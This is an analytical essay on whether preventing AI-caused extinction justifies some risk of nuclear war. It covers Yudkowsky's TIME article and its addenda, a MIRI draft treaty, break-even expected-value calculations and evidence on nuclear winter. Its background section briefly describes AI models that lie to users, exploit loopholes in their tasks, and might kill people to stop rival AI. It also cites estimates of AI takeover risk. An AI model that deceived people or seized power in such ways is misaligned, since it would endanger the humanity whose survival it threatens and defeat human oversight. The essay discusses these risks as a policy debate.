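# Whether preventing AI extinction justifies accepting a risk of nuclear war

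## What exactly is being claimed, and who has claimed it?

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had spent about twenty years warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies this danger. He called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to the training of more powerful AI systems, and he wanted governments to enforce it with military force as a last resort, even at some risk of nuclear war. He reasoned that humanity could survive a nuclear war, terrible as it would be, but not the wrong kind of AI. Whether this justifies the proposal is hard to settle, partly because people who argue about it often have different claims in mind.

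### The terms of the argument

The AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT consist mostly of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions of them or more. In a training run, computers adjust the weights automatically, using a huge body of text and other data, until the system's output improves. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI staff, proposes to outlaw runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies had already exceeded that limit by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as many FLOP.

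Training runs of this size need thousands of specialised chips (GPUs), which companies house in datacentres, large sites that supply power and cooling. A worldwide ban on large training runs is at least conceivable because the chips are expensive and few firms can make them. In this debate, a rogue datacentre is one that trains AI in defiance of such a ban.

Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and many AI companies openly say they want to build it. In the articles of their treaty, Scher and colleagues define it more narrowly, as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That is a practical choice for a legal text, but it makes superintelligence dangerous by definition, so a sceptic may fairly ask for separate reasons to think that very intelligent AI would be dangerous.

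Those reasons depend on misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human survival or interests. Developers do not write a model's weights directly, so they cannot write a particular goal into them, and current training leaves visible faults. Scher and colleagues point to models that lie to their users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Such faults do limited damage in a weak system, but a misaligned superintelligence might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or, without any hostility, it might use up what they need to live. Yudkowsky compares humanity's fight against a superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against a leading chess program. He adds that humanity would get no second attempt, because the first failure would kill everyone who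 could have learned from it. Critics dispute every step of this argument, and people who have thought hard about it disagree widely on how likely extinction is.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with one chance in ten of winning £100 has an expected value of £10. In the same way, a modest chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a larger chance of a smaller one, and the argument for accepting some risk of nuclear war to prevent AI extinction uses this reasoning. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The estimate means little unless it specifies a period and the conditions it assumes. Yudkowsky's assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding. Someone who gives a much lower figure for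 the next fifty years may agree with him about that case but doubt that anyone will build superintelligence in that period.

### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky wrote the article in response to an open letter, also from March 2023, that asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He did not sign it. He wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years or more. He called for an indefinite halt with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for a training run, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient.

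Under the proposal, if intelligence services found that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the halt, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats should make it explicit that "preventing AI extinction scenarios is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". The allied nuclear powers should be willing to accept "some risk" of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

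The last two statements make different claims, although people quote them together. The first ranks two catastrophes, while the second proposes accepting extra nuclear risk in exchange for fewer large training runs, which would not necessarily prevent extinction. A reader who accepts the ranking still needs some reason to think that a given datacentre would otherwise have killed everyone. Yudkowsky's reason is that nobody can calculate in advance which run will cross the critical line, and that a laboratory might cross it without noticing. He also put no number on "some risk", so readers could take it to mean anything from a remote possibility to a probable war.

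Many readers assumed the worst. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented a willingness to risk nuclear war as a preference for it, and the article said Yudkowsky was asking the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research. He replied with two addenda. The first, on 30 March, concerned force in general. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that a writer who proposes a treaty should admit the harm it may cause, including sanctions that starve families and wars that kill people. He distinguished this from violence by private individuals, which he did not endorse. He also wrote that threatening force and then not having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it, so the proposal cannot be softened by treating the airstrikes as a bluff.

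In the second addendum, of 31 March, Yudkowsky denied having suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to join the halt. He had meant that the allies should destroy a rogue datacentre with conventional weapons, even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply. The risk of nuclear war in his proposal is therefore the risk that the other side retaliates with nuclear weapons. He supported the taboo against being the first side in a conflict to use them. Although he used the word "preemptively", the attack he had in mind is a preventive strike, because it is aimed at a danger that may still be years away.

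Yudkowsky's clarification refutes the charge that he wanted to use nuclear weapons against other countries, but it does less to reduce the danger. He imagined that Britain, the United States and China all believed large GPU clusters might kill everyone, and that Russia went on building one. He wrote that it would not be in the three countries' interest to let Russia proceed, even if Russia were certain to answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons. Accepting a certain nuclear attack goes well beyond accepting the "some risk" in his article. He would presumably say that the case is extreme and that announcing the policy is meant to prevent it. Still, justifying a strike that is certain to bring a nuclear reply requires a far larger reduction in extinction risk than justifying one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reply.

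He argued separately for announcing the threat in advance. He said both world wars began because states had not made clear what would lead them to fight, so an alliance that really would strike must say so well beforehand. He thought this would hold even if the allies were wrong about AI, since the worst result is that Russia expects them to back down and they don't. He conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that a threat to strike a non-member would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

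### The deleted tweet

Yudkowsky went further on Twitter than he had in TIME. Someone noted that he had alluded to nuclear risk and asked how many people may die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across all cognitive domains). He answered that enough people must survive, close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population" with a margin to spare, and that they must be able to keep feeding themselves. Humanity, he said, could then still hope to reach the stars. He later deleted the tweet, reportedly because he worried that some people would read it as a call for a nuclear first strike.

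It was not such a call. But the article had spoken of running a risk of nuclear war, while the tweet accepts nuclear devastation itself. A tiny fraction of today's population could sustain itself, so the answer allows for the death of nearly everyone now alive. Some readers defended it by pointing to nuclear deterrence, in which governments already commit themselves to devastation to stop an enemy from winning. Others replied, rightly, that threatening an outcome to prevent it differs from saying one would choose it, which is what the tweet does.

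Yudkowsky's answer is defensible only on the unstated assumption that AGI would certainly kill everyone. In that case, a world with some survivors would be better than a world with none, and few of his critics disputed that. If AGI had, say, a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the same answer would mean giving up billions of lives for certain to avoid a possible extinction. Critics who called the tweet monstrous mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky about this probability.

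### Three separate claims

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three claims that a person can accept or reject one at a time.

The ranking is the claim that human extinction is worse than a nuclear war that leaves survivors. It compares two outcomes without considering their probabilities, so someone can accept it without accepting any risk of nuclear war.

The trade-off is the claim that some added risk of nuclear war is worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction by AI. It depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone if no one intervenes, how much enforcement would reduce that likelihood, and how much it would increase the likelihood of nuclear war. Someone may hold the ranking as firmly as Yudkowsky does and still reject the trade-off, either because they think AI will probably turn out safe or because they expect airstrikes to achieve nothing.

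The policy claim is that governments should announce all this and act on it. It requires that the trade-off favour enforcement, that governments have the standing to make the trade, and that they can carry it out without causing something worse. It also has its own supporting arguments, such as Yudkowsky's point that vague red lines start wars. He makes all three claims and presents them together in the article, which helps explain what happened next.

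Vice made this slide, moving directly from the ranking to a policy that Yudkowsky did not propose, nuclear threats against states that continue their research. But it also raised a serious objection to the trade-off. It took the United States and China as the two countries most likely to bomb each other's datacentres, and argued that any such strike would start a war, "full stop", which could kill billions. If that is right, "some risk" badly understates the danger. The objection is strongest if the two powers remain rivals over AI. Yudkowsky wanted both of them inside the agreement, so that the strike would fall on some third country, but he did not explain how they would be brought into it, and Vice considered it "asinine" to think that one nuclear superpower could persuade another to stop.

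Richard Ngo (2023), in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, offered a more general explanation of why such statements are misunderstood in public. He drew on a distinction between decoupling and contextualising norms. Under decoupling norms, listeners judge a claim on its own, apart from its possible implications. Philosophers follow these norms when they compare outcomes, so one of them can say that a child's accidental death is worse than the murder of an old person, all else being equal, without seeming to endorse murder. Under contextualising norms, listeners expect a speaker to answer for what the claim seems to imply. Policy debate mostly follows contextualising norms, so "X is worse than Y" sounds like an invitation to bring about Y in order to avoid X.

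Ngo's own example of Y is "a war", and he lists reasons why a person might rank the outcomes as Yudkowsky does and still refuse to start one. They might follow a rule against starting wars, whatever the consequences. They might fear that endorsing one war makes other, unjustified wars more likely, or think that people entrusted them with the power to start a war only because they believed it would go unused. They might also refuse because many others dispute the facts or have different values. In that case, acting alone on their own view would resemble acting selfishly in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by doing so but all end up worse off than if they had held back.

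These last reasons apply to Yudkowsky's policy more directly than he allowed. He did not want one country to act alone, and a broad alliance that gives advance notice is much less open to the charge of unilateralism. But in his example, the alliance would bomb Russia because of beliefs about AI that Russia does not share. In Yudkowsky's favour, Ngo also noted that people openly advocate widely supported interventions backed by force in international affairs, and he urged readers not to confuse such lawful force with violence by individuals.

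One commenter under Ngo's post thought the public had simply misread the article. In this commenter's view, people familiar with deterrence would fit the sentence about nuclear exchange into what they knew, and everyone else would replace it with something simpler and crazier. Another answered that a few minutes' thought would have shown this sentence to be the one most likely to cause trouble, and that "run some risk" could have been worded more clearly with no downside. A third saw a real disagreement about how far anyone should go to slow AI down, which seems the best account of the dispute that remained after Yudkowsky clarified his meaning. His addendum corrected a factual error about who fires first, but it gave people who thought doom unlikely no reason to find the airstrikes more acceptable.

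### The claim in treaty language

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues, with the same condition as in TIME, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, start from the book in their November 2025 draft and turn the call for a halt into treaty articles. Yudkowsky argued for a halt because he considered extinction close to certain without one, but they hold that even a 10% chance should be enough to make governments act.

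In the body of their report, enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, after which countries could turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. The treaty text in the appendix is more explicit about force. Under Article XII, headed "Protective Actions", a member state may sabotage AI development by cyber operations, seize chips, or take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware", against members and non-members alike. Such action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, and it must stop once the threat has gone. The article rules out annexation and regime change as aims. Scher and colleagues spell this out, where other treaties leave it implicit, because they think clarity makes the deterrent work better, a reason similar to Yudkowsky's.

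The trigger is wider than the word "superintelligence" suggests. A state needs credible evidence of current or imminent activities aimed at developing superintelligence, but the treaty's definitions treat any unauthorised development beyond its limits as having that aim. Read literally, they would already make a country outside the agreement a target if it repeated the training run behind DeepSeek-R1, subject to the tests of necessity and proportion.

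The draft is less outspoken about nuclear war than Yudkowsky's TIME article was. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues call the creation of a single superintelligence by a non-member "comparable in danger" to a mass thermonuclear exchange, whereas Yudkowsky had ranked extinction by AI above such an exchange. They make the United States and China the founding members of the governing council, which would prevent the clash between the two that Vice feared, as long as the agreement held. Their precedents for military action are the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Members would also promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or retaliate for it, but a nuclear-armed state outside the agreement would have made no such promise. In Article XII and their notes on it, Scher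 and colleagues neither exempt such a state from attack nor discuss how it might respond.

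## How does the comparison work as a calculation?

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating its inputs honestly.

### The condition

Suppose first that nobody enforces a halt. Let p₀ be the probability that AI causes extinction in that world, and q₀ the probability of a nuclear war. Let E be the loss if humanity goes extinct and N the loss if there is a nuclear war, both in the same unit, such as lives. The expected loss from the two dangers is

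p₀ × E + q₀ × N

An enforced halt changes the probabilities to p₁ and q₁. It also has costs that arise even if no nuclear war follows, such as delayed medicines and lost income, which can go under the single letter C. With the halt, the expected loss is

p₁ × E + q₁ × N + C

The halt comes out ahead if this total is the smaller one. Collecting the E terms on one side and everything else on the other gives

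(p₀ − p₁) × E > (q₁ − q₀) × N + C

The left bracket is the extinction risk averted, and the right bracket is the added nuclear risk. So the halt is worthwhile if the extinction risk averted times the loss from extinction exceeds the added nuclear risk times the loss from nuclear war, plus the other costs.

If C is small enough to ignore, dividing by N gives the largest added nuclear risk that the halt can carry:

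break-even risk = extinction risk averted × E/N

The ratio E/N works like an exchange rate. If extinction is twice as bad as a nuclear war, each percentage point of extinction risk averted pays for two points of added nuclear risk. (A fall from 30% to 20% is a fall of 10 points.)

The short formula simplifies in several ways. Ignoring C favours the halt. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, burden industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course would. Yudkowsky adds starvation from sanctions and deaths in conventional wars. But the formula also leaves out benefits of a halt, which Scher and colleagues expect to reduce misuse of AI, mass unemployment and instability between states.

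The formula also adds the losses from nuclear war and AI, which counts people twice if they die in the war but AI would otherwise have killed them. The error is small when both probabilities are low. It is large for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon even with a halt in place, since most of the war's victims would have died soon anyway.

Accounting for time is a bigger problem than double counting, because small annual risks add up and the probabilities have to cover the whole future, or at least the whole life of the policy. If enforcing a halt added half a percentage point of nuclear risk every year, the total over the thirty years Yudkowsky had in mind would be about 14%. Some nuclear risk would exist without a halt, though. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt states to strike first. An uncontrolled race might therefore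 raise q₀, which would reduce the added nuclear risk.

Finally, N is an average over wars of very different sizes, and the method assumes that governments should maximise expected value, which many philosophers deny.

### Counting only people alive now

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so extinction would kill 8.3 billion. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 5 billion, mostly through hunger. Estimates vary widely, and this one is for a very severe war. The ratio E/N is then 8.3 divided by 5, or 1.66.

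If an enforced halt lowered the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, it would break even on expected deaths at an added nuclear risk of about 17 points. With 8.3 billion people alive, the halt would avoid 830 million expected deaths, the same number that a 16.6-point increase in the risk of a nuclear war killing 5 billion people would cause. If the halt lowered the chance of extinction by only one point, it would break even at about 1.7 points.

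These terms justify much less nuclear risk than the phrase "extinction is worse than nuclear war" suggests. Counting only present lives, extinction is less than twice as bad as this war, so each added percentage point of nuclear risk must be offset by a reduction of at least 0.6 points in the risk of extinction from AI. In Yudkowsky's Russian example, a nuclear reply is certain. If that reply were a full-scale war that killed 5 billion people, the strike would have to cut the chance of extinction by at least 60 points. Someone who put the total risk from AI at 50% could not justify the strike on this basis, even if it eliminated that risk.

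In a smaller war that kills 1 billion people, E/N rises to 8.3, and averting 10 percentage points of extinction risk breaks even at an 83% risk of nuclear war. If only present lives count, the death toll matters about as much as any other term in the formula.

The other harms of a halt can matter too. Suppose a halt delayed medical progress, and the harm was equivalent to losing 100 million lives. If the halt cut extinction risk by 10 points, it would then break even at an added nuclear war risk of 14.6%, not far below the earlier figure. But cutting extinction risk by one point saves only 83 million expected lives, so a halt that achieved no more than that would do more harm than good even if it added no nuclear risk.

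### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed, and many people think this makes it far worse than the deaths alone would. On that view, E includes future lives as well as present ones, which changes the exchange rate greatly.

Let E be the loss from extinction and D the loss from a nuclear war that humanity survives, including any lasting damage to later generations. If E is 5 trillion lives and D is 5 billion, removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be just enough to justify a nuclear war that was certain to happen. Yudkowsky's deleted tweet makes sense only if D is this small relative to E or if AI is almost certain to kill everyone.

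The figure of a thousandth may be too low even if the number of dead is right, because survivors might rebuild a worse world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argued against relying on direct extinction numbers for this reason. A war that ruined the NATO economies and Russia, the commenter wrote, would leave China dominant just as powerful AI arrived, making a permanent dictatorship more likely. If such lasting damage raised D to 5% of E, the break-even risk of nuclear war for averting a tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk would fall from 100% to 2%.

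### If humanity might not survive the war

Yudkowsky's case rests on the claim that people would survive a nuclear war. Let s be the chance that they would not. The loss from a nuclear war then has two parts, extinction with probability s and the lesser loss D otherwise:

N = s × E + (1 − s) × D

If the doubt about survival, s, is 1% and D is a thousandth of E, N is about 1.1% of E. This lowers the exchange rate from 1,000 to about 91, so the break-even nuclear risk for averting a tenth of a percentage point of AI extinction risk falls from 100% to about 9%.

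A 10% chance of a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of ending humanity is a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. If a halt creates that risk and prevents an equal risk of extinction by AI, it does not reduce the total risk of extinction, and it makes a nuclear war that humanity survives more likely.

The next table gives the break-even risk for a halt that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, for different values of s and D.

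| Chance that humanity does not survive the war (s) | D is 1/2,000 of E | D is 1/1,000 of E | D is 1/500 of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the 1% row, making a survivable war four times as damaging barely changes the break-even risk, but raising s tenfold cuts it to about a ninth. In the 10% row, the death toll makes no visible difference. Once future generations count, the importance of a nuclear war depends mainly on whether anyone survives it.

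This holds only while s is well above D/E. If s were one in a million, D would dominate again, and the commenter's worry about a worse future would matter more than the chance of extinction. For someone who counts only present lives, s hardly matters. With 5 billion deaths, raising s from 0 to 1% lowers the break-even risk for averting 10 points of extinction risk only from 16.6% to 16.5%. So in research on nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that would follow burning cities, someone who counts only present lives needs the expected number of deaths, while someone who also counts future lives needs the small chance that nobody survives.

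The other harms also grow once the calculation includes the future. Suppose a halt raised the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny by 0.2 points, and such a tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. That would cancel the benefit of reducing extinction risk by 0.1 points, even without a nuclear war.

### Extinction risk averted and p(doom)

The formula uses the difference between p₀, the danger if nobody enforces a halt, and p₁, the danger that remains if someone does. Since p(doom) is roughly p₀, it affects these results only through that difference.

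A pessimist might put p(doom) at 99% but expect a halt to collapse within a few years and leave the danger at 98%. The halt then averts one percentage point of extinction risk and, counting only present lives, breaks even at 1.7 points of added nuclear risk. A moderate who thinks a halt would lower p(doom) from 15% to 5% can accept about 17 points, ten times as much. A high p(doom) leaves room for a large reduction, but the acceptable nuclear risk depends on how much the policy actually reduces it.

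In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover under plans that need different amounts of political will. His estimate was 7% under Plan A, which requires strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These are guesses, and takeover is not quite the same as extinction, but they illustrate how much the danger can depend on what people do. A policy lowers the risk by the full 68 points only if it moves the world from Plan E to Plan A, and a world that already makes some effort starts well below 75%.

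A halt would also only delay superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to hold it back until people can build it safely, possibly for decades. The extinction risk a halt averts is therefore the amount by which it lowers the chance that AI ever kills everyone. If a halt kept the world safe for thirty years but people learned nothing more about building superintelligence safely, it would avert very little extinction risk, although it would let people live those thirty years.

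A shutdown might not last long. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, does not recommend a complete shutdown. According to the AI blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, its forecasters are sympathetic to the idea but think such an agreement would be hard to sell and unstable over time, and that its collapse could be quite bad. He also reports a worry about slowdowns in general, that unused computing power would pile up and let AI leap ahead once the restraint ended. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, thinks a full shutdown has a chance. He doubts that a managed slowdown would work, because people working on alignment with AI help would probably converge on wrong answers.

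The extinction risk that a halt averts can be much smaller than p(doom). Suppose, for illustration, that p(doom) is 20% and that the halt is equally likely to hold or collapse. If it holds, better methods bring the danger down to 4%. If it collapses, the danger ends up slightly higher than before, at 24%. The average is 14%, so the halt averts 6 points. Counting only present lives, the halt breaks even at a nuclear war risk of about 10%, whereas using the whole 20% would have given 33%.

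Even the 6 points overstate the benefit of accepting nuclear risk. Most of an enforced halt would involve no danger of nuclear war, since it would consist of inspections, chip tracking, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against countries without nuclear weapons. The danger comes mostly from the willingness to strike a nuclear-armed state, so the right comparison is between two treaties that differ only in that willingness. If the treaty without it would leave the risk of AI extinction at 16%, the willingness to strike lowers that risk by only 2 points and breaks even at about a 3% risk of nuclear war.

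Supporters of enforcement have a reason to expect it to make a bigger difference. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. If that is right, a halt without enforcement gains very little time, and most of the benefit comes from enforcement. But enforcing a halt against a small state without nuclear weapons carries much less nuclear risk than enforcing one against Russia, so the two cases need separate calculations.

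### Is the plan "absolutely insane" below 20%?

In an online discussion of the TIME article, one critic granted that Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone who thought p(doom) was above 99% if things went on as usual. The critic, who put it below 20% and said most AI experts did too, called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone with an estimate that low. A defender answered that even a 15% risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AI than of nuclear war. Both argued from p(doom), which supports neither conclusion without further numbers.

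The critic was thinking of American airstrikes on China. Suppose these carried a 50% chance of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the strikes would have to lower extinction risk by about 30 percentage points to be justified. For someone who puts that risk at 20%, the strikes would fall short even if they removed the danger entirely, so on that estimate the critic is right. Someone who puts it at 99% would still need the strikes to remove nearly a third of the danger, and bombing datacentres might not do that in a country that could rebuild them underground.

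The verdict changes if the nuclear risk is lower, as it might be with China in the alliance. If the policy raised the chance of nuclear war by 2 percentage points, it would have to cut the risk of AI extinction by only 1.2 points. For someone whose p(doom) is 20%, that means removing about 6% of the danger, which is not an insane thing to expect. If future generations count, with s at 1% and D at a thousandth of E, the policy would need to cut extinction risk by only about 0.55 points even if it carried a 50% risk of nuclear war. Someone could object to counting the future that way, but the objection would be about values, not p(doom).

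The defender's reply adds probabilities to the ranking of the two dangers, but leaves out how much a policy would change either danger. The critic later asked the more useful questions of how likely a nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese datacentre, and how much of the risk from AI the strategy would remove. The calculation needs the answers to both questions, together with E/N.

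### Why a 10% chance of extinction does not settle it

Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction "unacceptable" and say that tolerating it would be wholly inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. Nuclear power regulators, for example, demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

This is a strong argument for a peaceful halt. Preventing even a fair part of those 830 million expected deaths would justify a great deal of lost income and delayed technology. Supporters still have to show that a halt would work, but its main cost is economic, and that cost would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefit.

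Nuclear risk is a different kind of drawback, because the same standard rules it out too. A 1% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people is 50 million expected deaths, and no safety regulator would license a power station with that level of risk. A rule that forbids unacceptable risks gives no guidance when the only way to reduce one is to increase another. The two risks then have to be weighed, which requires an estimate of how much extinction risk a policy would avert. The 10% figure sets only an upper limit on that amount, since no policy can avert more than 10 percentage points of a 10% risk. Counting only people alive today, no policy can therefore justify adding more than about 17 percentage points of nuclear risk, and a realistic one would justify much less.

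In the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war should the other side escalate, saving the human race ought to. The claim is persuasive if the war really would save the human race. They contrast their view with that of a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power from superintelligence and a 5% chance that it kills everyone. A reckless state, they say, might gamble on those odds. On that leader's figures, a policy that removed the danger completely would break even at about 8% added nuclear risk, so there would still be a case for risking war, but a narrow one.

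Scher and colleagues cannot rely on Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, which assumes that extinction is nearly certain. If the risk of extinction is 10% and only present lives count, Scher and colleagues would have to show that being ready to strike nuclear-armed states lowers that risk by at least 0.6 percentage points more than inspections and sanctions alone would, for every percentage point it adds to the risk of nuclear war.

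## How bad would a nuclear war be, and would humanity recover?

The 0.6-point figure assumes a war that kills 5 billion people and leaves the rest alive. Published work supports that death toll only for a very large war that fills the upper atmosphere with soot and stops all international trade in food. Many of the wars that might follow an airstrike on a datacentre would kill fewer people. There is much less evidence about s, the chance that nobody survives, than about the number of deaths.

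### The weapons and the possible wars

Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired. Russia had 5,420 and the United States 5,042, together 86% of the total. China had 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. All of these figures are estimates, because governments keep the exact numbers secret.

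SIPRI's tables summarise findings that their authors publish in more detail in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and on the Federation of American Scientists website. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give the same totals there but slightly fewer warheads deployed with operational forces, about 3,912 compared with SIPRI's 4,012. They also estimate that the United States, Russia, Britain and France keep about 2,100 warheads on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

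A nuclear war could use only a small share of the world's warheads. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report commissioned by the US Congress, sets out four baseline scenarios: a single detonation, a regional war with 150 warheads, a strategic exchange of 400 and a large war between major powers with 2,000. The committee of scientists behind the report thought a state was more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it, although some earlier analysts had assumed it would fire everything.

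Yudkowsky's proposal could lead to any of these wars. A nuclear power might respond to the loss of a datacentre by firing one weapon at an allied air base and then stop, or the two sides might keep retaliating until they had fired most of their weapons. A war between the United States and China could resemble the 400-warhead scenario, given the size of China's arsenal, but the United States has 1,770 deployed warheads and could make the war much larger.

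### From burning cities to famine

The heat from a nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If the fires merge into a firestorm, the column of hot air above them can carry soot many kilometres up. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, which limits the harm it does, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further, and winds spread them around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, the land cools, rainfall declines and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

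In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues estimated how many people would go hungry after a nuclear war. They took six amounts of soot from earlier studies of possible wars, rather than modeling the fires themselves, and put each into a climate model, with the soot release starting in mid-May. They fed the resulting changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into models of ocean fisheries and of four crops: maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They then worked out how many people each country could feed from its own production at the end of the second year, after it had used up its stores.

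The table below gives the study's scenarios, with soot in millions of tonnes and the power of each weapon in kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The last column shows the share of the study's 6.7 billion people who would be without food. The study used population and food data for 2010.

| Soot | Weapons on cities | Power of each | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of population |
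|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers attacks on the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and Britain. In every row, hunger threatens far more people than the explosions kill. With 150 million tonnes of soot, average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 14.8°C, and calories from the four crops drop by about 90% three to four years after the war. During the last ice age, the global average temperature, including oceans, was about 5°C lower than now.

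How people respond also affects the number of deaths. For the figures in the table, Xia's team assumed that countries would stop exporting food and that each would divert half of its livestock's grain to people. If governments instead shared all food equally around the world, gave people all the crops that animals now eat and wasted none, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row would therefore come from the breakdown of trade as much as from the cold. Cooperation would not be enough at 150 million tonnes, because the world's supply of food calories would fall by about 77%, to roughly 650 kilocalories per person per day, and people cannot live on that for long.

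The model leaves out things that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer. It also leaves out things that would help, such as hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets from such foods for the 150-million-tonne case, but its assessment depends on how much industry, energy and trade would survive, which is also very uncertain. Xia and her colleagues thought it would be hard to make all the necessary changes by the second year.

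Some of the damage would not depend on soot. Speakers at the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, warned that fragile supply chains would spread disruption around the world. Many countries depend on imported grain, fuel or fertiliser, so a war could starve people far from the fighting without causing any cooling. The direct deaths in the table therefore understate the total toll, even if the critics of nuclear winter are right.

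### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Those critics doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner et al. (2018), from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated an India–Pakistan war with one hundred 15-kiloton weapons, like the war in the first row of the table. They modelled the fireball, the fires and then the response of the climate. They found small, brief temperature changes, mainly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

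A retired Australian meteorologist traced the disagreement to two choices in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020). Modellers who predict severe cooling assume that a city contains more burnable material, and the two sides also differ in how much soot they put into the climate model and at what height. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, argued that Reisner's team had underestimated the soot because they assumed too little fuel and too much wind, stopped simulating the fire too early, and left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into clouds, which would help carry smoke upwards.

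In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's team answered the objection about fuel with new simulations over a range of fuel loads, and said that their wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for a firestorm. They accepted that dealing with the heat from clouds would take more work. Their results therefore weaken the case that a small regional war would cause severe cooling, but do not disprove it. They also do not cover a war between the United States and Russia, which would involve more powerful weapons and much larger and more numerous fires.

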